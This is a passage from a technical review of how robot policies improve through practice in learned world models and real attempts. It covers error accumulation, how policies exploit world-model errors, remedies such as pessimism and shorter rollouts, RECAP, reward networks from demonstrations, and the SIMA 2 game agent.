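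The policy still needed real data. When real data made up only 10% of the training mix, the policy lost much of what it had learned and succeeded 5% of the time. Of the four mixtures tested, 60% real data worked best, and 90% was worse. The method also took substantial computing power. The video model trained for about a week on 16 high-end processors, then for another three days on eight for each task.

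RISE runs its self-improvement loop only in imagination, although its title describes the policy as self-improving. The video model and value function stay fixed throughout, and the improved policy collects no real data, so if the conveyor belt slowed down, the system would keep training for the old speed.

### Does updating the world model help?

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict both future images and whether the task had succeeded. They fine-tuned it on 80 to 100 real attempts per task, including many near misses, then used reinforcement learning inside the video model to improve a VLA policy. The improved policy made new real attempts, which they added to the video model's training data for the next round.

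In 30 tests of each task on a real arm, the original policy placed a cup on a plate four times and pushed a cube into a dustpan eight times. After one round, the counts were 11 and 12, and after two they were 15 and 16. Each round restarted from the original policy, so the second gain can't have come from building on the first round's practice. The most natural explanation is a better world model. Liu, Bai and colleagues saw one example in which the first world model led the policy to move in front of the cube, and adding the policy's real attempts to the model's training data corrected the mistake.

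Still, the second gain was only four successes in 30 on each task. The experiments also did not include a comparison with a policy trained directly on the same real attempts. With equal real data, the updated world model may therefore have been better than the old one, but we don't know whether using a world model was better than not using one.

In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) mostly kept their world model fixed while they trained a policy inside it by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o judging whether each imagined attempt succeeded. Without any new real data, the policy's success rate on a real arm rose from 4% to 72% for putting an eggplant in a sink, from 8% to 78% for putting it in a basket, and from 40% to 58% for opening a drawer. It stayed at 62% for closing a drawer, the only task on which training in a conventional simulator gave better results.

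Sharma and colleagues also tried imitating successful imagined attempts, as VLAW does, with the same amount of imagined practice. This reached only 10% and 17% on the two eggplant tasks. They suggest that imitation is more vulnerable to errors from the world model and the judge. VLAW may have avoided some of this problem because its world model and success detector were first trained on the robot's own attempts at the same tasks.

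In a final experiment, Sharma and colleagues updated the world model with about 100 real attempts at each of the four tasks. Further practice in the new model raised success at closing the drawer from 62% to 95%. But practising in the test scene may have mattered more than updating the model. In another experiment, a policy trained in the old world model from just the opening image of the test scene closed the drawer every time, although it got worse at most of the other tasks.

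A cleaner experiment would start with three copies of one policy and a single batch of new real attempts. One copy would practise in the existing world model, another in a model updated with the new attempts, and the third would learn from those attempts directly. If all three had equal computing time and the second did best, its advantage would come from updating the model. No study of these robot systems compared all three.

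### Imagined variations during real practice

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplemented real practice with imagined attempts. A robot arm learned by reinforcement learning, starting from 20 demonstrations, with a person intervening when necessary. As the arm practised, the system made slightly altered copies of its recorded movements, for instance by scaling them up or down by as much as 20%. A world model predicted what each altered movement would have done, and a reward model labelled the result. Meanwhile, the system used new real attempts to update the world model in the background.

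Xue and colleagues' method resembles Dyna more closely than VLAW or RISE does, because it trains the same value function on real and imagined experience together. Errors in the imagined experience can spread from one value estimate to the next, so the researchers capped the imagined share of each training batch at 30% and used less while the policy was still uncertain. They also balanced imagined successes against imagined failures.

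With a world model, average success across five tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, the same kind of real-robot training without one. Average training time fell from 83 to 64 minutes, so extra real attempts can't explain the gain. Two tasks improved most, by 32 percentage points each. Success rose from 63% to 95% for inserting a block into a hole, and from 10% to 42% for moving a ring between pillars, the hardest task.

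Tests of the individual safeguards gave less clear results. On the insertion task, removing the schedule for introducing imagined data reduced success to 61%, and removing the balance of successes and failures reduced it to 76%. Yet removing both left it at 86%, although training took more than twice as long as with the full system. If each safeguard helped on its own, removing both should have lowered success more than removing either one. The runs may have varied a lot, or stopped at different stages of learning.

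Xue and colleagues also report 64% for VLAW, but they trained their version only once, on 20 demonstrations and 50 imagined successes, without VLAW's repeated updates. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how the original system performs.

### Planning with imagined video

World models can also improve an agent by generating plans for it. *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SILVR, a system in which a video model takes a current image and a written task and generates a short video of the robot doing the task. An inverse model then turns the frames into actions, which the robot carries out. The successful attempts become new training data for the video model.

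The system first learned from demonstrations of eight simulated tasks and was then tested on 12 others. It attempted each task 30 times per round, and both the video model and the inverse model learned from the successes. The average success rate rose from 14.7% to 44.2% after four rounds. With the same number of attempts, the success rate of a policy that predicted actions directly and imitated its own successes rose from 5.6% to 23.2%.

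Although both methods made the same number of attempts, however, SILVR's higher starting success rate gave it more to learn from in the next round. At the starting rates, 30 attempts would give SILVR about four successes per task and the imitation policy fewer than two. The imitation policy still improved more relative to its starting success rate. A further test suggests that a shortage of good data held that policy back. When Luo, Zeng and colleagues trained a policy of the same type on 120 attempts by the final video planner, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, slightly more often than the planner itself.

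On a real robot arm, SILVR learned to push cups and open drawers in colours that were missing from its demonstrations, using 30 to 36 attempts per round. The system combined its own video model with a larger one trained on internet video, and without the larger model its performance stalled or declined from round to round. In simulation, the gains nearly stopped after about five rounds. Luo, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the planner had settled on one way of doing each task and kept collecting similar attempts, and they suggest making it explore more varied plans.

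## How policies exploit errors in the world model

The policies in the last section improved by practising in world models that were partly wrong, which always carries a risk of model exploitation. Imagined results can mislead for two separate reasons. Small prediction errors accumulate over a long attempt and distort the score of any policy, even one that never trained in the model. Training also favours behaviour whose results the model overestimates, and this can mislead even when each attempt lasts a single step.

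### How small errors accumulate

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits how far small errors can distort a policy's score. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. The largest possible total is then 1/(1 − γ). For a given state and action, take the true probability of each next state, subtract the model's, and add up the absolute differences. The largest such sum over all states and actions is the model's L1 error. Half of it, δ, is the most probability that the model can put in the wrong place at any one step. In its simplest form, the lemma is:

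error in a policy's total reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and an L1 error of 0.01, δ is 0.005 and the bound is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. The largest possible total reward is 100, so if a model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's total reward could be off by half the maximum.

A sharper form of the lemma, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes from work by Lobel and Parr, reduces this to about 33. A simple accident can produce an error that large. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for every step that a block stays on the table, and at each step the block has a 0.5% chance of falling off for good. The expected total is about 67, but a model that leaves out the accident predicts 100.

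The square in the formula makes task length matter a great deal. At γ = 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, and the same model error allows a mistake of at most 0.5 out of 10, a twentieth of the scale instead of half. But the lemma requires δ to hold for every state and action, whereas engineers usually measure average error on recorded data. Ross and Bagnell's analysis showed that a model can be far less accurate in the states a new policy reaches.

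In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how error accumulates in a video world model that generates a few frames at a time, each time starting from its own latest frames. They gave the model recorded action sequences and compared its video with the true one. On a standard measure of visual difference, the error was 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. Because the actions were recorded, no policy could learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

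### How training selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The plan with the best score will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. If every plan really succeeds half the time and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the winner's predicted success rate will be about 75%. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 82%. The model's score for a plan picked in advance would be unbiased, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the highest score.

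The choice does no harm in this example because all the plans are equally good, but it does when the model is least accurate about bad plans. Suppose 50 familiar plans are each worth 70 points, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 2. Another 50 unfamiliar plans are each worth 40 points, and the errors about them have a standard deviation of 20. The highest predicted score will be about 74 among the familiar plans and about 85 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will choose an unfamiliar plan nearly nine times in ten and get 40 points when it could have had 70.

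In practice, similar plans share errors, so 100 plans offer fewer than 100 independent chances of finding a plan that the model overrates. But a training algorithm does more than pick from a fixed list of plans. Once it finds an action that the model overrates, it can shift the policy toward that action over thousands of updates.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. In a world with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable once the available policies include all the small variations on at least one policy. The result still holds if only near-optimal policies are available. In the proof, any small change to a policy that raises its imagined reward and lowers its real reward produces a wrongly ranked pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the model must rank all policies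 correctly.

The theorem does not show that the wrong rankings are large, or that training will find them, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious one becomes possible. If δ = 0.005 and the designer accepts wrong rankings only when the margin, in the model or in reality, is at most one step's maximum reward, the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), can be up to about 15 steps.

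### A box that moved by itself

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned from scratch in a video world model trained on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot. It soon found ways to lift the box that worked only in the model. In one imagined attempt, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force". The play data presumably contained many moments in which a lifting pose and a lifted box appeared together. If a model learns this association but not that lifting requires contact, the policy can lift the box in the model without first grasping it.

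The team then ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and updated the world model. They did this seven times, collecting between 11 minutes and an hour of data per round and 4.4 hours in all. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

This is an efficient way to choose data, because the policy has already exposed the errors that affect its score. Images from before and after the updates show that the box no longer moved by itself. But Amigo and colleagues do not report how a policy trained in the original model performed on the real robot, so it is unclear how many of the eight successes were due to the repairs. A policy that only imitated demonstrations succeeded 7 times in 10.

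WoVR tests the same idea under controlled conditions. Jiang and colleagues began with a VLA trained on one demonstration of each task in LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that stood in for the real world. They trained a world model on the VLA's attempts, then improved the VLA inside it by reinforcement learning. Some grasps succeeded in the world model but failed in LIBERO. During training, the success rate in the world model kept rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed after the team updated the world model with attempts by the improved policy.

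On two groups of tasks, they compared this update with other uses of the same number of attempts:

| Use of attempts in LIBERO | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 2,500 for direct reinforcement learning | 55.9% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, for a fixed world model | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy, for a fixed world model | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved one, for an updated world model | 82.5% |

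A thousand more attempts by the starting policy added less than 2 percentage points, while a thousand by the improved policy added almost 7. This is good evidence that a world model needs data from the policy currently training in it. The table also comes close to the three-way comparison missing from the robot studies in the last section. It probably understates what direct learning can do, though, because the direct method needs many new attempts to work well, and the comparison did not equalise computing time.

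### Do world models follow commands?

A generated video can look realistic and still show the wrong response to an action. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested for this with 1,750 action sequences. These were expert demonstrations, slightly altered demonstrations, demonstrations replayed from a different starting state, actions chosen by a trained policy, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements. The team ran each sequence in a simulator and compared the path of the robot's grippers there with their path in the generated video.

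All six world models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on other kinds of action. The error in the gripper's path, on a measure that combines position and rotation, rose by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 cm. Some videos became visually incoherent, while others showed the arm moving smoothly and plausibly but not following the specified actions. The second failure is more dangerous for training because the video looks correct, so the policy gets credit for a movement it did not command. The error is also largest for unfamiliar actions, which a policy in training is likely to try. Training on a wider range of actions reduced the error in all six models.

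Chen and colleagues also adapted VLAW's training procedure to new tasks and robots. In their comparison, Ctrl-World, the world model VLAW uses, was trained on expert data, while their own model, WorldSync, was trained on a wider range of actions. Each real-robot result comes from 25 attempts.

| Task | Before | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
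| Stacking cups (two rounds) | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Pen collection dropped by only two successes, too few to show that practice did harm. Over all four tasks, practice in Ctrl-World raised the total from 59 successes in 100 attempts to only 61, while practice in WorldSync raised it to 78. WorldSync also had a different design and extra training signals, so the wider data may not explain the whole difference. These results do not contradict VLAW's, because the tasks, robots and initial training of the world model were different.

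### Shorter imagined attempts

The simplest protection against accumulating errors is to stop before they grow large. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts many short imagined attempts from states that the agent has really visited. Let *k* be the number of imagined steps, *p* a measure of how far the policy has changed since it collected the data, and *m* the model's error per step in the states that the current policy reaches. For rewards of at most 1, their bound on the gap between imagined and real reward simplifies to:

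gap ≤ 2 × [γ^k × p / (1 − γ)² + k × m / (1 − γ)]

As *k* grows, the first term shrinks because longer imagined attempts depend less on where the old policy went, while the second grows because every extra step adds model error. One more step lowers the bound only if *m* is smaller than γ^k × *p*. Imagined practice is therefore worthwhile when the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. Otherwise, the best length is zero, which means not using the model. In Janner and colleagues' first, more cautious version of the bound, the best length was always zero. They justified short attempts by measuring how slowly the model's error grew as the policy changed.

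As in Dreamer, short attempts make the policy depend more on its value function. WoVR partly avoids this by starting some of its imagined attempts late in the task. It gives the world model recorded frames from shortly before the original policy usually fails, such as just before a grasp. The model can then show the grasp without first generating the whole approach.

Without these late starts, average success on the two groups of LIBERO tasks fell modestly, from 82.5% to 79.7%. The method needs recordings of real attempts that reached the difficult moment. It also uses one fixed moment per task, which may become less relevant as the policy improves and begins to fail at other points.

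The complete WoVR system did much better than WMPO, an earlier method that trains a policy in a video world model without these protections. The difference was especially clear on LIBERO's long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate: success stayed at 13.8% with WMPO but rose to 35.8% with WoVR. On a real Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 64% with WMPO and to 80% with WoVR. On a less precise arm, WoVR raised average success from 16% to only 29%.

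### Penalising doubtful predictions

Shorter attempts still let training select errors. A *pessimistic* method addresses this more directly by lowering a plan's score when the model is uncertain about it. In the earlier example, suppose the planner subtracts two standard deviations from every score. The best familiar plan falls from about 74 to 70 and the best unfamiliar one from 85 to 45, so the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan. But pessimism protects the policy partly by keeping it close to what it already does, so it can also reject good unfamiliar plans. One that was really worth 90 would typically score 50 and lose to the familiar plan.

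MOReL (2020) ends an imagined attempt when it reaches a transition the model is too uncertain about. Uncertainty is usually measured by how much several models disagree, and exploration methods such as Plan2Explore reward this disagreement. A robot can combine the two approaches by seeking disagreement when it gathers real data and avoiding it when it practises in imagination.

The penalty depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty, but several models can share the same errors, and a single model can be overconfident. Amigo and colleagues generated eight versions of each imagined attempt and compared the variation among them with the actual error. The variation was about two thirds of the error for their large video model, but little more than a quarter for a smaller model with a Dreamer design. A penalty based on the smaller model's variation would have been much too weak.

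A different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to detect unreliable video. They had a world model predict the outcome of recorded actions, compared the result with what really happened, and trained the detector to estimate the mismatch without seeing the real outcome. It gives each eight-frame segment a score *H* from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). The system then reduces the reward for that segment:

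adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × reward

With α = 0.3, a success in a segment with H = 0.8 earns 0.76 instead of 1, and with α = 1 it earns 0.2. The formula can lower the reward for a false success, but it cannot raise the reward for a good action that the world model wrongly shows failing, since that reward is already zero. The training method also compares each attempt with others in its group and rescales the rewards. If every attempt in a group is equally unreliable, the rescaling cancels the penalty.

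In a small test on 50 segments labelled by people, the detector ranked an unreliable segment above a reliable one 94% of the time. The benefit to the policy was less consistent. Average success over three groups of LIBERO tasks was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that never updated its world model. Most of the gain came from one group, where success rose from 69.2% to 77.2%. In another, it fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a stronger penalty raised it to 66.2%. Developers would therefore have to tune α, which they can do only by testing the policy outside the world model. On a real humanoid, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and WoVR in 29, too small a difference to show which is better.

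### Stopping when real results get worse

Several of the policies that Yin and colleagues trained for comparison with PlayWorld began to choose actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense on the real robot. This exploitation was worst when a policy kept returning to a few imagined states with high rewards. Yin and colleagues suggest testing the policy on the real robot during training and stopping early, or penalising it for moving too far from the original policy.

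Tests on the real robot reveal exploitation whatever its cause, but they use up the robot time that imagined practice is supposed to save. They also bring back the selection effect on a smaller scale. Suppose ten saved versions of a policy all succeed 70% of the time. If the team tests each version 20 times and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be about 85%. The team needs to test the chosen version again to get a fair estimate.

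### Accurate models and useful models

Most of these remedies are based on the assumption that a more accurate world model is better to practise in. In 2020, Nathan Lambert and colleagues challenged this assumption and named the problem *objective mismatch*. Developers train a world model to predict what happens next but then use it to choose actions, and better predictions do not necessarily lead to better actions. In one experiment, Lambert and colleagues altered a model of a cart balancing a pole so that a controller using it performed much worse, even though the model's accuracy on recorded data hardly changed.

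If a model takes ten points off every plan's score, its scores are wrong but the best plan still ranks first. A model may be useless for lifting boxes, despite excellent average accuracy, if the one thing it gets wrong is whether the gripper has hold of the handle. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can generate convincing video while getting contact wrong. In the HaWMPO test, picture quality was a misleading guide to reliability, because the segments that people labelled unreliable tended to have better-looking frames.

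Conversely, a better policy does not prove that the world model is accurate. According to the study of action-following, imagined video might improve a policy just by showing it more varied images, even if the video responds wrongly to actions.

One approach is to train the model on what matters for the decision. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight to data near good behaviour. The *value equivalence principle*, from the same year, goes further and requires only that the model lead to the same value estimates as the real environment. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and Atari games, learned a model of roughly this kind, which predicts rewards and values without reconstructing the board or screen.

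A model that learns only what affects the current reward may leave out what a robot needs to know after the table or the task changes. It also learns little from attempts that earn no reward, unlike DreamerV3's model, which learns to reconstruct images. WorldSync takes a middle course by training the model to predict the difference in outcome between two attempts that began identically but used different actions. This alone reduced the error in the gripper's path by 14% on ten simulated tasks.

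### When imagined practice makes learning worse

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found a more basic problem with Dyna-style methods. They compared MBPO with SAC, the model-free method it is built on, so the only difference was the imagined experience. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a popular set of simulated robots, MBPO learned faster. They then tried 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. With the same settings, MBPO did no better than a random policy on six of them, while SAC learned them all. A second Dyna-style method, ALM, failed on the same six.

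Poor predictions partly explain the failures. On the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of what it was predicting. On the six failed tasks, it stayed above 25%, and on the hopping tasks it exceeded 100%, which is worse than always predicting zero. These were one-step predictions on the model's own training data, so shortening the imagined attempts could not have helped.

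Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which has no errors to exploit. MBPO improved on tasks where it had failed before, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not learn faster than SAC. Exploitation cannot explain that result. Another possible cause is the amount of training. MBPO updates its networks 20 times per real step, compared with once for SAC, and networks trained so heavily can lose their ability to learn. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two tasks, but SAC with the same resets did even better.

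The problem had gone largely unnoticed for five years because researchers mostly tested MBPO on Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental, at least for this group of methods. DreamerV3 also learns from imagined experience but performs very well on the DeepMind tasks, so the gap does not affect every such method. In a 2025 follow-up, *Fixing That Free Lunch*, the two researchers traced much of the failure to two design choices. MBPO's model predicted movements and rewards on very different scales, and it predicted the next state in a form that made its errors larger. With both corrected, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of seven difficult tasks.

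## Improving the policy from real attempts

A policy that learns only from real attempts cannot exploit a world model's errors, but every attempt takes robot time. Imitating only the successful attempts, as the filtered-imitation baseline for VLAW did, discards what the robot could learn from the failures. Researchers have found several ways to use the failures, though most still need people to judge attempts, reset scenes or demonstrate corrections.

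### How RECAP works

RECAP is a method from Physical Intelligence, the company that makes the π0 family of VLAs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, used it to teach a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Their VLA had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on demonstrations of each task. RECAP repeats four steps:

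1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function trains on all the data for the task so far. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function is used to label each action as positive or negative, depending on how much progress followed.
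4. The VLA trains to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra line of text in its input. When the robot goes back to work, the input always contains the positive label.

The reward is −1 for every step and 0 for finishing successfully, with a large penalty for failure. The value of a situation in an attempt that will succeed is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. To label an action, the system looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

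advantage = r(t) + … + r(t+49) + V(o(t+50)) − V(o(t))

Suppose the value function predicts that making the coffee will take 400 more steps. One second and 50 steps later, it predicts 330 more. The estimated total is now 380 steps, 20 fewer than before, so the advantage is 20. If the robot instead drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds, the prediction might rise to 450, which would make the total 500 and the advantage −100.

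An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% qualified. Human corrections get the positive label whatever the value function predicts, which makes sense only if the operators correct well.

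The improved policy has a simple formula. Let π(a | o) be the probability of action *a* in situation *o* across all the data, and π(a | o, positive) its probability among the actions with the positive label. Then:

new probability ∝ π(a | o) × [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

Suppose the data contains 100 grasps of a cup, 30 from the right and 70 from the left. Of these, 24 from the right and 16 from the left are labeled positive. Grasps from the right therefore make up 30% of all grasps but 60% of the positive ones. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π(a | o, positive), so the new policy grasps from the right 60% of the time. With β = 2, it does so 84% of the time.

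If the advantages are correct, the new policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Using a β above 1 requires the probability of an action both with and without the label, so the system leaves out the label 30% of the time during training to let one network learn both. Amin and colleagues mostly used β = 1 because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

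On the T-shirt task, RECAP completed far more successful folds per hour than two older ways of using the same data, advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and PPO. Like RECAP, AWR imitates the recorded actions, but it gives little weight to poor ones. It produced a fairly reliable but slow policy. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, raises or lowers the probability of each action directly.

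### Practice and coaching

Amin and colleagues' main measure was throughput, the number of successes per hour, which rewards both speed and reliability. After practice, throughput more than doubled on espresso and on a laundry task with 11 kinds of clothing, and the failure rate on both fell by about half. The final policy succeeded at least 90% of the time on everything except this laundry task, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The system also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for over two hours. These long runs suggest useful robustness, but without a comparison run of the earlier policy under the same conditions, they don't show how much of it came from practice.

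The doubled throughput cannot be attributed only to the robots' autonomous attempts, because the training data also included attempts with human corrections. For espresso, there were 414 autonomous attempts and 429 corrected ones. For the varied laundry, there were 450 autonomous attempts and 287 corrected ones. The team did not report results for either task without the corrections. Folding T-shirts and shorts gives clearer evidence about learning from autonomous attempts, because nobody corrected the robot during practice. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster.

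Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

The team also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the original policy often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted only folds with the collar facing up as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The result shows that RECAP can remove a known fault, but it is unclear whether it did so without human corrections. Because the test used only one shirt and one starting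 position, it also provides little evidence about faults that nobody has identified.

People remain part of the loop in three ways: they judge the outcomes, reset the scenes and provide corrections. The corrections matter partly because RECAP explores very little. The policy tries new actions only through its own randomness, so if it never happens on a way out of some awkward position, the data contains no good action to label. A person then has to demonstrate one. (Each round also retrains from the original pretrained model to avoid drift.)

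### Rewards from demonstrations

Ghasemipour and colleagues' block-pushing system improves without outcome labels or corrections. It uses a network, trained on demonstrations and then frozen, to detect success and compute the reward, which is the decrease in the network's estimate of the number of steps remaining. RECAP, by contrast, keeps retraining its value function on the robot's own attempts.

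Ghasemipour and colleagues show what their reward encourages by splitting it into two parts. Let V be minus the estimated number of steps, and γ the discount factor of 0.9:

r(t) = (1 − γ) × V(o(t+1)) + [γ × V(o(t+1)) − V(o(t))]

The part in square brackets gives the policy earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The other part is higher in situations from which a demonstrator would finish quickly. The policy can therefore become more efficient than the demonstrators, but the reward still favours situations that they handled well. This helps keep practice productive, but it could also discourage an unusual recovery that passes through positions where a demonstrator would have struggled.

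The improvement from 45% to 75% described at the start of this report was in simulation. On real tables, the team started with two policies, one trained on 20% of the available demonstrations and the other on 80%. Both succeeded about 62–63% of the time, so quadrupling the demonstrations had made almost no difference. After about 20 hours of practice moving one block to another, both reached 87–88%. The number of practice episodes was only about 3% of the number of demonstrations of that task in the full set.

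One person looked after three or four tables at once, putting back fallen blocks and shuffling the blocks on any table that had gone five minutes without a shuffle. Compared with the espresso result, this is stronger evidence that a real robot can improve through its own attempts, because nobody showed the robot what to do or told it whether it had succeeded. But the robot was tested on the same kind of task it had practised, so the result doesn't show how it would cope with a change.

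A further experiment replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the reward network had seen in training. The policy moved the banana to the right place about 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after roughly eight hours of practice on two tables. A banana spins when pushed off-centre, and the robot learned to avoid this by pushing at the middle or the tips. The improvement shows that the policy adapted to an unfamiliar object through further learning, although the initial 63% suggests that it could already handle much of the change.

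For practice to work here, the reward network had to recognise progress with an object it had never seen. The network was built on PaLI, a model trained on images paired with text. To test how much this pretraining mattered, Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the reward network in simulated block-pushing while keeping the same starting policy. One replacement used image and language models that had been trained separately, and the other started with random weights. The original network gave the best results. The randomly initialised one gave the worst, and practice with it produced hardly any improvement when only 10% or 20% of the demonstrations were used. The original network trained on 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than the separately trained models did with 80%.

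Pretraining also helped when the surroundings changed. The team trained a policy and a reward network on real tables, then let the policy practise in the simulator. Success rose from about 22% to 59%, as high as imitation achieved with 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations. Progress was much slower with the separately trained models. Transfer normally goes from simulation to reality. The team expects a similar benefit in that direction but didn't test it in this experiment.

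The reward network can assess only what the cameras show. In the peg-insertion task, the cameras could not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team had the simulator give the policy a small extra reward when it did. A real robot would need another sensor to receive this reward. With the extra reward, 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts produced a better policy than 10,000 demonstrations did.

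### Turning failures into corrected actions

A failed attempt shows what went wrong, but usually not what the robot should have done instead. RECAP gets this information from human corrections. *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the corrections with actions chosen by learned models. Its policy, world model and value function first trained on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. The world model and value function then trained on about 400 attempts the robot made in three hours without human control.

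Suppose the robot reaches for a sock and closes its gripper too high. The system searches its successful attempts for a moment with a similar value and image. The policy then proposes several new movements, each a blend of what it would do in the failed situation and what it would do in the successful one. The world model predicts the result of each movement, the value function scores the prediction, and the highest-scoring movement replaces the original in the training data. Copying the action from the successful attempt works less well, because the sock may lie in a different place.

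The method learns from real failures but uses a world model to decide what would have fixed them. Each prediction covers one short movement of 30 steps from a situation the robot actually reached, so errors have less room to accumulate than in a long imagined attempt.

Average success over seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81% after 25 demonstrations and two rounds of 20 attempts per task. On the five tasks that used a Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, the average rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. RECAP without human corrections reached 61.3% with the same number of attempts, and RISE, which practises in a video model, reached 76.0%. Each policy had only 15 test attempts per task, so differences on individual tasks are unreliable, but the lead over RECAP across the five tasks is 18 successes in 75 attempts.

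The comparison probably makes RECAP look weaker than it is in normal use, since Amin and colleagues collected hundreds of attempts per round and included corrections. It still suggests that labelling actions as good or bad is less useful when a robot has few attempts to learn from. Adding the corrected actions to π0.5, a VLA that had trained on robot data, had a similar effect. Its success rate on the Stretch tasks was 88.0% with the corrections and 68.0% with RECAP.

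Chen and colleagues also directly tested recovery from the robot's own errors. They chose 30 moments from failed attempts and restored the scene to each one. The robot then made one corrected movement before the original policy took over. It completed the task 19 times after the movement that the models ranked highest, 10 times after the median-ranked movement, and once after the lowest-ranked. The team gives no success rate for the original policy from these moments without a correction, but notes that it typically repeated the failure.

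The ranking also matters during training. Training the policy on movements chosen at random from the same proposals gave an average success rate of 52.0% on the Stretch tasks, compared with 62.7% without any corrections. Bad corrections evidently hurt the policy because it learns to imitate them.

The corrections also mostly cover small errors. In a sample of 37 failed attempts, the system found usable corrections in all 14 where the arm had strayed only slightly from a successful path, typically by less than about 3 cm. It found them in 10 of the 15 attempts with larger but recoverable errors. In the other eight attempts the damage was irreversible, but 18% of the video frames from those attempts still passed every check and entered the training data. These frames made up only about 7% of all corrections, so they probably did little harm, but they show that the models don't reliably detect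 when a failure is irreversible.

The human videos made a large difference. Final success on the Stretch tasks was 52.0% without them and 61.3% when an equally large set of robot recordings replaced them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the videos helped because they contain a wider range of household objects and scenes, though the two data sets also differ in camera viewpoint and actions. People still had to reset the scenes and label the outcomes throughout.

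### Self-improvement in games

Games need no physical resets, so the rest of the loop is easier to automate. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent, also called SIMA 2, that plays 3D video games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is based on a small version of Google's Gemini model. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then through reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check.

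SIMA 2 improves at a new game with the help of two other Gemini models. One proposes tasks that look achievable from the current position, and the other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts and plays again. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of attempts.

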